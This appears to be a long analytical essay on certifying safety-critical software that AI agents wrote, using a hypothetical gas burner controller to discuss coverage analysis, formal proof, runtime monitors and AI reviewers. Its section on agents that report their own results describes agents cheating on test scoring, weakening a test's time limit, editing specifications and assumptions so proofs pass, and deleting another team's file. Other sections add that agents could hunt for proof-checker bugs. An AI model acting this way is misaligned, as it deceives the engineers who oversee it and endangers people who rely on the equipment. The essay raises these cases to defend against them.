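Tools can deal with the mistakes at the top of the table, probably more reliably than a tired reviewer. The mistakes further down require somebody to understand the system, though often that means understanding the requirement or the burner rather than the code. A company could therefore justify TD1 without anyone reading all 40,000 lines. It would have to show what catches each possible mistake, and it couldn't count the engineer's signature as a check.

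### What coverage analysis finds

The restart routine in the table is an unintended function, meaning something the software does that nobody asked for. Requirements-based tests are bad at finding such functions, because no requirement leads to a test of them. Structural coverage analysis helps by recording which parts of the code these tests executed. If no test ran the restart routine, either a test is missing or the routine shouldn't be there.

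Holloway stresses that DO-178C treats coverage as a measure of how thorough the tests are, not as a kind of testing. The required coverage rises with the software level, from none at Level D. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

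Suppose the burner controller keeps the gas valves open if it has detected no fault (A) and either sees a flame (B) or is still in the short ignition period (C). In code, that is "A and (B or C)". Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: no fault | B: flame | C: igniting | A and (B or C) | (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Open | Open |
| FTF | False | True | False | Closed | Closed |
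| TFF | True | False | False | Closed | Closed |
| TFT | True | False | True | Open | Open |
| FFT (not run) | False | False | True | Closed | Open |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, yet the valves change from open to closed, so A affects the outcome by itself. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFT and TFF for C. With n conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. The minimum here is 4 tests instead of 8, and for a decision with ten conditions it is 11 instead of 1,024. Holloway recounts that the aviation committee wanted to explore all the logic in Level A software, found this impractical, and adopted MC/DC as a compromise.

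The last column shows what happens if an agent puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests still pass, and they still achieve 100% MC/DC coverage on the faulty code. But this controller opens the gas valves during ignition even when it has detected a fault.

One of Martin's constraints, mutation testing, could expose this weakness. A mutation tool makes small changes to the code and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, they are too weak to detect the change. A tool that moved the brackets would show that the four tests pass on both versions, but not which version is right. Determining that takes either a written requirement that the valves stay closed whenever there is a fault, or a person who knows that they must.

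Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the agents omit the code that locks the burner out after repeated failed ignitions, the tests can still execute all the existing code. Seemann considers a missing test to be the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write the tests before the code.

Agents aiming for full coverage could write a test that runs the unexplained restart routine and records whatever it does as the correct result. This would close the gap in the coverage report without removing the unintended function. DO-178C guards against this by requiring tests to come from requirements, but agents that write the requirements could add one to match the routine. The safeguard then depends on whether the safety engineers question that requirement.

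### Rule checks at AUMOVIO

Code can do well on a check without being better, as the figures behind the AUMOVIO coding-rule scores show. Zinovyeva and colleagues, who work for Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, had language models write their own versions of 822 functions that AUMOVIO's engineers had already written for production, 574 in C and 248 in C++. They counted how often each version broke the assistant's rules. In C, the best-scoring model averaged 1.22 coding-rule violations per function, against 2.45 for the engineers' code. For the architecture rules, the figures were 0.54 and 2.20.

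The models put defensive checks everywhere, such as a test that data exists before a function uses it. The engineers often left these checks out because another part of the program already guaranteed that the data existed. The pattern-matching checkers couldn't detect that guarantee, so they counted the missing check as a violation. In C++, where the rules gave more weight to the company's own conventions, the engineers had fewer coding violations than the best model, 0.84 against 1.25.

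Extra checks take up memory, complicate timing analysis, and can be dangerous. If the burner's shutdown function returns immediately when its sensor data is missing, it satisfies the rule but leaves the gas valves open.

Zinovyeva and colleagues did not test whether the generated functions compiled, passed unit tests or met their requirements, so the study can't show how good the code was. The nine developers in the pilot seem to have judged it more cautiously than the checkers did. Only one said the code always followed the rules, while five answered "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never".

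The study still supports the verified-output view in one respect. Zinovyeva and colleagues let developers run the verify tool themselves because, they argue, the model that wrote a piece of code is badly placed to decide whether it needs scrutiny. They also warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family may miss the same defect. (Whether other AI systems could act as reviewers is a question for a later view.)

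### Agents that report their own results

This view depends entirely on test results being genuine, and on the burner project the agents run the tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring of their work, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary they should have respected.

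Cheating rates differ greatly between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% and its newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

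If the burner's agents reported on 2,000 tasks and cheated at these rates, the company would have 16 false or misleading results with the best model and 1,256 with the worst. The real numbers could be much lower, since Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios that give agents an opportunity to cheat. Even 16 would be a serious problem if nobody knew which results they were.

Tampering is fairly easy to prevent. The company can run the final tests on a separate machine that the agents can't change, with expected results that somebody approved beforehand. Nobody has to understand the code to do this. It is harder to stop an agent from defeating the purpose of a test. An agent that has to make a failing test pass might change the closing time that the test permits from one second to two. Running the test wouldn't reveal this change, but a person who compared the test with the requirement would notice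 it.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The "overarching properties" that the FAA has worked on with NASA suit this view better than DO-178C's long list of objectives. An applicant would show that a product has all three:

- Intent: the defined behaviour of the product is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want from it.
- Correctness: the product does what its defined behaviour requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
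- Innocuity: any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

None of these mentions who wrote the software or who read it. The applicant chooses the evidence and has to argue that it is sufficient. That argument would supply the reasoning that Holloway and Graydon found missing from DO-178C.

In the burner example, verified output works best for establishing correctness. The company could combine static analysis, coverage and tests on a separate machine, and explain which mistakes each would catch. Intent depends on whether three readings and one second are right for this furnace. The engineer can settle that with people who know burners, without reading the code, but checking the code against its requirements won't settle it.

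Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show for agent-written code. Coverage analysis can find the parts that no requirement explains, but the company also has to argue that each part is harmless, which means somebody or something has to work out what it does. If the agents gave each of 800 functions a defensive check that no requirement explains, the company would have to make 800 of these arguments. The agents could delete the checks in an afternoon, but some of the checks might be there for a good reason.

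## The view that proof or containment can shrink what must be understood

Supporters of this view accept that people must understand whatever safety depends on, but they want to make that part as small as possible. The burner company needs 800 arguments about defensive checks only if somebody has to account for all of the agents' code, and two established techniques could remove most of that work. A mathematical proof can show that the code meets a specification, so that people read the specification instead of the code. A small program can also monitor the large one and shut off the gas when something goes wrong, so that people need to understand only the small program.

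### A proof about the flame filter

The corrected flame filter acts after two readings without a flame. It might look like this, where n counts consecutive readings without a flame, up to a limit of 2:

```
if flame:
    n = 0
else if n < 2:
    n = n + 1

if n == 2:
    close_gas_valves()
```

Before anyone can prove anything about these lines, somebody has to write down what should be true of them:

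- A precondition must hold before the code runs. Here, n is 0, 1 or 2.
- A postcondition must hold afterwards. Here, n is 0 if there was a flame. Otherwise it is one more than before, but never above 2. If n is 2, the valves are closed.
- An invariant must hold throughout the program's life. Here, whenever n is 2, the valves are closed.

A prover, a program that searches for proofs, then works through the cases. With a flame, n becomes 0. Without one, 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and 2 stays 2, and the code closes the valves in the last two cases. The postcondition therefore follows from the precondition. Proving the invariant requires induction. The invariant holds when the controller starts up, with n at 2 and the valves closed. If every routine that changes n or the valves preserves it, it holds after any number of readings. No test campaign can cover every possible sequence of readings,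 since even thirty readings, which take 12 seconds, can form about a billion sequences.

The prover also checks that code calling a procedure meets its preconditions. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) give an example in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. A procedure replaces the character at a given position in a string, on the precondition that the string has such a position. For a five-letter string, the prover accepts a call with position 2 and reports a problem with position 10.

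The same kind of check would fail on the burner's ignition routine. There is no flame before ignition, so n is 2, but the routine has to open the valves anyway. A burner that satisfied the invariant as written could never be lit, so the invariant needs an exception for the ignition period, with a time limit. If the engineer forgets the limit, the proof will also succeed for a controller that stays in ignition mode forever and never closes the valves.

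### What people still have to read

Nobody has to read the proof, because a proof checker can confirm that each step obeys the rules of logic. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

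A checked proof says less than it may seem to, though. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that it establishes only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. The checker can't determine whether those definitions match the real program, or whether the specification is what people want. (Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that this part takes expertise.)

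The proof for the flame filter assumes that nothing else in the program changes n, that the sensor is working, and that the command to close the valves closes them. It doesn't cover the one-second limit. Two missed readings take at most 0.8 seconds, which leaves 0.2 seconds for the valves to move, but only if the filter runs every 400 milliseconds. Showing that it does requires a separate analysis of the worst-case running time of every task on the processor.

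Ladkin's *The Use of Formal Methods* lists other ways a proved system can fail. The developers may change the design after somebody has checked it, the compiler may translate the code wrongly, or someone may have altered how the processor carries out its instructions. Ladkin proposes a chain of rigorous demonstrations, from the safety requirements through the design and source code to the instructions that run on the processor. People still have to get the safety requirements right.

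The proof checker must also be trusted. Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, relies on a small core program called a kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The bug made a bogus proof of a few lines appear to have been checked, while Anthropic's genuine proof of the theorem took 13 million lines. People rarely stumble on such bugs, but an agent that retries a failed proof thousands of times has many more chances to find one. As a simple precaution, the burner company could run the final proof through more than one kernel. Lean (2026) lists several that were written independently in different languages.

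### Credit for proof in the standards

Both main families of standards already have rules for this. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use formal analysis instead of some reviews and tests. The method has to be sound, which means it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't, and the applicant has to justify every assumption. Some testing on the real hardware is still necessary. When proof replaces tests, the applicant can't rely on test coverage to find missing requirements or unintended code, the same problems that make innocuity hard to show. DO-333 therefore calls for other evidence that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing extra.

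For systems under IEC 61508, the newer document is IEC TS 61508-3-2 (2024), a technical specification on mathematical and logical techniques. It explains credit in terms of "assurance points", each consisting of two items, such as a design and its source code, and a provable property relating them. Successful use of some or all of these points increases the software's systematic capability, which is the degree of confidence, from SC 1 to SC 4, that the software is free enough of built-in faults for a given SIL. The scope statement doesn't specify how much a particular proof increases systematic capability, so the burner's assessor would have to judge.

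The specification also acknowledges that a proof may be too complex for an assessor to check reliably in full. It defines a proof checker as software that does this job. What it demands of people is an unambiguous, rigorous safety specification in a formal language, and a note describes three ways in which one could be inadequate. Each could happen on the burner project:

- It could fail to rule out some dangerous behaviour, as the invariant without an ignition limit did.
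- It could be ambiguous, for instance about when the one-second limit starts.
- Its language could be too crude to separate dangerous behaviour from harmless behaviour. If the language has only "flame" and "no flame", it can't distinguish a flicker from a loss, and the burner will shut down needlessly.

Car makers can also use proof. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* goes through the car standard clause by clause and argues that software units developed with its SPARK process will comply. A company without NVIDIA's resources could follow the same steps, but it would have to convince its own assessor.

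### The price of a proof

Proof has been respectable for decades, but few companies could afford it. The standard example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. According to Tolmach and Klaus, it has about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for every line of C. If effort grew in proportion to length, the burner's 40,000 lines would take 92 person-years. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, needed less proof for its size. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

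Dafny is a programming language that proves much of a program automatically, but the programmer must still supply hints such as invariants. In 2025, Dafny's developers were using language models to add these hints. Galois, a formal methods company, found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to act as project manager.

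Progress was much faster in 2026. Between February and April, Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, worked with Claude Code on a verified compression library. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 sessions over two months. The main theorem is that, for every input below a fixed size, decompressing the compressed data returns the original.

In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem went further by using Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Because the proofs cover compiled code, they don't depend on trusting the compiler. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that a program will exit normally,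 without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs during the work.

These proofs establish much less than seL4's. A burner controller could satisfy the same property and still leave the gas on. Claude also didn't have to invent the specifications, because Anthropic derived them from existing tests. But proving a given property now clearly takes far less effort, even for harder properties. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, meets the format's published specification.

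Products for safety engineers are starting to appear. On 26 November, AdaCore, the company behind SPARK, published a description of GNAT Foundry, which pairs AI-generated code with SPARK proof, in *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*. AdaCore says that the product "proves every line", but this is the vendor's own claim, and the phrase doesn't specify what is proved about each line. SPARK can show that a procedure has no run-time errors or that it meets its full postcondition, and the burner needs proof of the full postcondition. In a separate trial, an AdaCore engineer had an agent translate part of an existing C++ system into SPARK. The translation worked automatically, but the automatic proof did not get very far. The system had no comprehensive requirements, which made it hard to prove anything about it.

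*PDD Kit* from GitHub Next and Microsoft Research comes closest to the workflow this view needs. Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype in which a team reviews and signs off on what the software should do, and an agent then writes the code along with a proof. Tests cover whatever the team can't prove. People spend their time on the intent instead of reading every line of code.

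Proofs also need upkeep. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* warns that a small change to the code, or a new version of the prover, can break a proof even though the program is still correct. Experts can spend a lot of time finding out why. Agents could presumably repair many broken proofs overnight, but they might change the specification to do it. The burner company would have to keep the specification in a file that the agents can't edit.

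### Where proved systems still fail

The evidence that proof works is unusually good. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs after testing C compilers with randomly generated programs for three years. They spent about six processor-years testing CompCert, a formally verified compiler. The version then under development was the only compiler they tested in which they could not find a case of wrong output code.

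CompCert has had bugs, but *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found none in the parts that the proof covers. Most of the bugs were in the last stage, which prints the processor's instructions, and two were in the rules for interpreting the source code.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate several computers over a network and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. When a member of the safety engineers' mailing list quoted the count, Faria (2017) replied that the count alone could mislead. Fonseca and colleagues had found no bugs in the proved protocols in more than eight months of searching. All 16 were in the specifications,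 the tools, or the "shim layer", a thin piece of unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system and network.

Morrison's compression library had a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running the library 105 million times on machine-generated inputs. According to an excerpt on the blog jmason.ie, this revealed no memory errors in the application code and two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software every Lean program needs to run.

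The library's main theorem also shows how little a specification can require. A program that always returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. Users would notice that their files weren't getting smaller, but nobody would notice a missing ignition limit on the burner until an ignition failed.

These results are encouraging for an assessor because they show which parts of a system need scrutiny. In the burner, one such part is the shim layer, the code that reads the flame sensor and drives the valves. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes a way of producing proved firmware for small controllers, but the interpreter that runs the firmware has no proof yet. The assessor could ask for intensive testing of these unproved layers and close human reading of the specification, and spend little time on the proved code.

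#### Specifications that agents write

This gets harder if agents also write the specification. Tolmach and Klaus collect several results from 2026. When frontier models wrote formal models of real systems, they scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. When one team asked Claude to model the program Etcd, it produced almost exactly the specification in a well-known paper's appendix. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

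One clear example is the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). An AI tool translated this into Lean and made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

An agent on the burner project could do the same without intending to cheat. If it can't prove that the valves close after a failed ignition, it might add the assumption that ignition always succeeds, and the checker would accept the proof. The engineer would then have to notice that one line among the assumptions. This is much easier than finding a fault in 40,000 lines of code, but only if the list is short and the engineer can read formal notation.

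A full specification of what the controller does might be long. The company can shorten it by proving only the safety properties and leaving the displays, communications and ordinary temperature control unproved. It then needs reason to believe that the unproved code can't interfere with the proved code.

### A simple controller in reserve

Containment starts from the assumption that the large program will sometimes be wrong. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine. A simple, well-understood controller stands by, and a small piece of decision logic switches to it when the machine is about to leave the states from which the simple controller can recover.

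ASTM International's standard practice F3269 applies the idea to aircraft under the name run-time assurance. A safety monitor watches a complex function and triggers a switch to a recovery function if necessary. Developers must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level the hazard requires. The scheme is attractive for software that nobody has read, because the complex function can have weaker evidence.

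The difficult part is switching early enough. Imagine a drone that must not cross a boundary. It flies at speed v, the monitor and switch need a time t to react, and the recovery function brakes at a rate a. The monitor has to act while the distance to the boundary is still at least

d = vt + v² / 2a

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone's stopping distance d is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. A monitor that waited until the drone reached the boundary would always act too late. Someone therefore has to understand the drone's speed, brakes and delays, but can ignore how the complex software plans its route.

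The burner is an easier case because it has a safe state. The monitor only has to shut off the gas, so it doesn't need a second controller that can run the furnace.

### A 600-line monitor for the burner

Under IEC 61508-3, all of a program counts as safety-related by default if it carries out both safety functions and other functions. If it carries out safety functions with different SILs, all of it has to meet the highest SIL. A company can treat the parts separately if the design makes them independent enough, but it has to document the justification.

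The burner company could ask its agents to split the controller into two programs. A 600-line monitor would read the flame sensor, limit the length of each ignition and control its own gas valve. The remaining 39,400 lines would handle temperature, displays and communications and control a second valve on the same pipe. Gas could flow only when both valves were open, so the large program could stop the gas but could not keep it flowing once the monitor had closed its valve. The engineer would study the monitor thoroughly and would not read the rest.

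The 61508 Association tells assessors that safety and non-safety parts are independent only if they have separate memory, processor time, inputs and outputs, so that neither can ever deprive the other of something it needs. Without separate memory, the large program could write past the end of a list and keep resetting the flame filter's n to 0, so the monitor would never count to 2. The proof of the filter would still be valid, but its assumption that nothing else changes n would be false. If the company couldn't rule this out, all 40,000 lines would have to meet SIL 3.

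The company would have to argue several things, and most of them don't concern the unread code:

| Claim | Evidence | Who or what has to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting off the gas prevents the explosion | Hazard analysis | People who know the furnace |
| The monitor's requirements cover every way in which the large program could cause the explosion | Hazard analysis, and a list of everything the large program controls | People who know the furnace and the wiring |
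| The monitor meets its requirements | A proof, or close reading of 600 lines | A proof checker or the engineer |
| The monitor acts in time | Timing analysis and trials with the real valve | The engineer |
| The large program can't disturb the monitor | Separate hardware, or proved separation on shared hardware | The hardware designer |

Even without AI, this is affordable. At seL4's rate, proving 600 lines would take one expert about 17 months.

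Separation also makes testing useful again. Suppose the monitor fails once in every 1,000 times that the furnace needs it. If the large program leaves its valve open after a flame loss once a year, both protections will fail together about once in 1,000 years. If a worse program did this every week, perhaps because it kept blowing out the flame with too much air, the interval would fall to 19 years. The company therefore needs only a little evidence about the unread code. Under the formula for failure-free hours, it takes about 26,000 hours of testing to show with 95% confidence that the code goes wrong less than once a year, compared with 30 million hours to show SIL 3 by testing alone. A hundred controllers on test benches would complete the 26,000 hours in 11 days.

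The tests would have to include realistic flame losses, and the calculation assumes that the two parts fail independently. But the calculation suggests that containment and testing together could support a claim that neither could alone.

### Where a monitor is not enough

#### Functions that cannot simply stop

Closing the gas valve is safe in most furnaces, but many other functions can't be stopped safely. An aircraft can't switch off its flight controls, and an infusion pump that stops may harm a patient who depends on the drug as much as an overdose would. In such cases the recovery function has to do the same job as the main system, if less well. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used control laws from the older 747. Boeing could do that because it already understood how the 747 behaved. A company whose agents wrote its first flight controller has no earlier design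 to reuse, and a recovery function that can land an aircraft won't fit into 600 lines.

There may also be no clear boundary at which to switch. The drone's monitor needs only a distance and a speed. A monitor for a car's steering would have to detect when the car is heading for something it shouldn't hit, which is much of what the complex software does. A monitor capable of that could be as hard to understand as the program it checks.

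#### Hazards that nobody told the monitor about

The burner monitor checks only for flame loss and how long each ignition lasts. Suppose an ignition fails and the large program retries ten times in two minutes without blowing air through the furnace between attempts. Each attempt stays within the time limit but leaves some unburnt gas behind, and the tenth spark may ignite all of it, even though the monitor has met its requirements.

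The large program could also supply too little air. The furnace would then produce carbon monoxide, but the monitor would not detect the problem because the flame would keep burning. To prevent this, the company would have to add an oxygen sensor and a rule to the monitor, or stop the unread software from controlling the air supply.

Ladkin's account of completeness explains why checking a specification doesn't remove this problem. Engineers can check that their requirements exclude every danger they can express in the specification's language. If the language has words for flame and valves but none for carbon monoxide, the check will pass without covering carbon monoxide. In Ladkin's own example, the requirements concern when to shut a stable door, and no analysis of them will reveal that the lubricant on its hinges is poisonous.

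Human-written software has the same weakness, but the programmer who wrote the restart routine might have wondered about leftover gas. If nobody reads the routine, the people in the hazard workshop have to think of it without that help. A partial remedy is to assume that the unread program could do anything its wiring permits. They would then ask what happens for every combination of valve, fan and igniter commands, and would probably find both of these hazards. A burner has few outputs, but a program that sends messages to a dozen other systems might have too many to work through.

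#### Shared hardware

The company might run both programs on one processor to save money. Hardware could then protect the memory, and an operating system could guarantee the monitor its share of processor time. But the operating system must then be trusted too, which is one reason for the interest in seL4. Its developers needed 20 person-years to prove it correct.

Even separate programs can fail together because of parts that neither controls. If both depend on a clock that runs at half speed, the monitor takes its readings every 800 milliseconds and needs up to 1.6 seconds to detect a lost flame. Nothing in its code would reveal this, because each reading would still be on time by that clock. Both programs would also fail if the flame sensor stuck at "flame" or a power fault held both valves open.

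A second processor with its own clock, sensor, power supply and valve removes most of these problems. If the same agents wrote both programs, the programs might still share a misreading of the requirements. But the monitor is only 600 lines, so the engineer could write it by hand.

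## The view that AI systems can do the reviewing and assessing

A small monitor can spare people from reading a large program, but only where the monitor can make the machine safe by itself. For flight controls and many other systems, somebody still has to check the whole design, and agents can write designs faster than people can read them. One answer is to have other AI models check them. A model can read the burner's 40,000 lines in minutes and reread them after every change. It also doesn't get tired, unlike the analysts who worked through half as much code at Darlington.

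Models could also check for conflicts between documents or requirements that people never get round to comparing. A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so 5,000 items make about 12.5 million. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, an NVIDIA presentation (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026), puts the number of pairs for a product at tens of millions, and the work of checking them manually at tens of thousands of engineering days. A human team presumably checks only the pairs that somebody suspects are related.

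### An AI reviewer for car software

Di Miscio and Saracino describe a tool that reviews the software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for cars. The tool can comment on a requirement but can't edit it, and an engineer decides what to do about each comment.

A review has eight phases. The tool starts up, validates the request, fetches the requirements from a database, and prepares and combines them with related material. In phase 6, specialised language-model agents judge whether each requirement is properly broken down, correct, complete and consistent. The last two phases store the results. Phase 6 is the only one that depends mainly on a language model, and five of the others are ordinary deterministic software. This lets NVIDIA analyse the possible errors phase by phase:

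| Error | Where it arises | Possible result | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: malformed input | Fetching the requirements | The tool reviews a corrupted requirement | Checks by the user, the input tool and the reviewer |
| R2: malformed output | Storing the results | A verdict flips | Checks by the user, at the interface and in the results database |
| R3: false alarm | Language-model agents | An engineer changes a sound requirement | Measures in the tool, rules for its use, later development steps |
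| R4: missed fault | Language-model agents | A faulty requirement goes forward | The same as for R3 |

NVIDIA tunes the tool to miss as few faults as possible and accepts more false alarms in return. Suppose 50 of the burner's 1,000 detailed requirements were faulty, and a tool tuned this way flagged 45 of them along with 180 sound ones. The engineer would review 225 requirements instead of 1,000, but five faulty ones would go forward unflagged. An assessor most needs to know how many faults the real tool misses, and the presentation doesn't give that number.

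Di Miscio and Saracino expect the tool to be rated TCL1 under ISO 26262, which means it would need no qualification. As with the agents that write the burner's code, that rating depends on high confidence that the tool's errors would be caught, and that confidence rests partly on people. NVIDIA treats the tool's findings as support for a human review and rules out using them as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. A company therefore couldn't cite the TCL1 rating as a reason to drop the human review, because the rating might no longer be justified without it.

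NVIDIA also wants dependable AI reviewers in place before it lets AI generate requirements. The burner project has done this in the opposite order.

### AI judges of safety arguments

Reviewing a safety case means judging an argument. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review four published assurance cases, including one for a pump that delivers pain relief and one for part of a self-driving system. The models applied four criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing such arguments as trees:

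- Can a reader follow the links from each claim to its evidence?
- Is the structure sound, with no circular arguments or unsupported claims?
- Is the argument complete and unambiguous as written?
- Does it survive attempts to defeat it?

With three prompt styles and five runs of each, this produced 960 reviews. The models graded each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average grades were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but their individual grades showed little or no agreement beyond chance. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 over the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt.

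A co-author then graded the reviews, again with 1 as the best score. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. GPT-4o averaged 3.59 without either.

The models' results on flaws that Yu and colleagues already knew about are more informative than these grades. The pump's safety case used the label G3 for two claims, one about giving too much of the drug and the other about giving too little. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first claim had no supporting evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither claim had any, although the second did. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims and duplicate labels, and a short script could have found every duplicate label.

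Nobody had a complete list of the flaws in these cases, so Yu and colleagues couldn't calculate a miss rate. They concluded that people still need to refine the reviews. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Current ones would probably do better, but calculating their miss rate would still require a complete list of the flaws.

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the near-zero kappa doesn't show that the two models do. They can disagree about how harshly to grade a case and still overlook the same flaw.

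### A hazard analysis that checks itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built for STPA, a hazard analysis method developed by Leveson. STPA involves listing the controllers in a system and the actions each can take, then identifying how each action could be unsafe. An action can be missing when needed, harmful when taken, badly timed, or can last too long or stop too soon. The burner's command to close the gas valves, for example, would be missing when needed if the flame went out and no command came.

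The tool splits the work between a language model and ordinary code:

1. The model proposes the losses to avoid, the hazards, and the controllers with their actions.
2. The code creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action.
3. The model fills in each entry or explains why it doesn't apply.
4. The code creates an entry for a safety constraint to match each unsafe action, and the model fills these in too.
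5. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, overconfident claims and standards that may not exist.
6. If the engineer wishes, other models analyse the same system and the tool compares the results.
7. If the checks found errors, the tool refuses to produce a PDF or send the report by email, unless the engineer overrides it and gives a written reason.

With three controllers that have four actions each, the code creates 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 entries, and the model can't silently skip one. But the model also proposes the list of controllers. If it omits the operator who can press the restart button, the code will create no entries for restarting, and all eight checks may still pass.

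Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a landing controller for drones. The model that listed the most unsafe actions averaged 183 per system, and the one that listed the fewest averaged 45. Either the short analyses missed many unsafe actions or the long ones contained a lot of padding. Safety engineers would have to analyse the same systems to find out which, and they have not done so.

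Giving a model detailed rules about safety analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a standard. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest barely changed the score. This is useful to anyone setting up an AI reviewer, but a model can follow every rule about how to write an analysis and still miss a hazard.

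### Certification tools at EASA's conference

EASA's AI conference in September 2026 included a contest called the AI Olympics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the ten finalists, chosen from 50 entries, included Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification and compliance requirements. EASA (2026) presented the contest as a chance for entrants to show their practices to the other participants, who voted for the medals. Reaching the final did not amount to regulatory approval.

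Xcert AI's chief executive told The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that the tool produced expert-level output in about half of cases during a six-month trial with the European Space Agency. In that trial, the tool wrote requirements for a mission control system and reduced effort by 57%, even counting the time people spent on reviews and corrections. A tool that drafts requirements can save time at a 50% success rate because an expert reads every draft and repairs the bad ones. If a reviewing tool were right only half the time, an expert would have to repeat the whole review to find its mistakes.

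### Who controls the checker, and which faults it misses

Safety standards often require reviewers and assessors to be independent as well as competent. This independence can be organisational, which depends on who chooses, instructs and pays the checker. It can also be independence of errors, which depends on whether the checker tends to overlook the same faults that the maker introduces.

The levels of independence in the standards concern organisational independence, which an assessor can check on an organisation chart. Among people, this is also a rough guide to whether their errors will be independent, because someone from another company has usually had different training and worked on different projects. It is a much worse guide for AI models. If an outside assessor used the same model as the burner company, the assessment could miss many of the same errors despite being completely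 independent organisationally.

Conversely, the burner's engineer could have another supplier's model review the code, and that model might make entirely different mistakes. But the engineer would write that model's instructions, and could rerun it until it approved the code, then discard the unfavourable reports. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built partly guards against this. It records the model, the settings and a digital fingerprint of each prompt and response, so that an outsider can detect later changes. An engineer who kept the only copy of the records could still delete a whole run.

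Organisational independence is easier to achieve than independence of errors. The assessor can choose the model, write the instructions and run the review without the company's involvement. The model is then the assessor's tool, and a person still signs the assessment. A contract can't ensure that errors are independent, so somebody has to measure whether they are.

#### The joint miss rate

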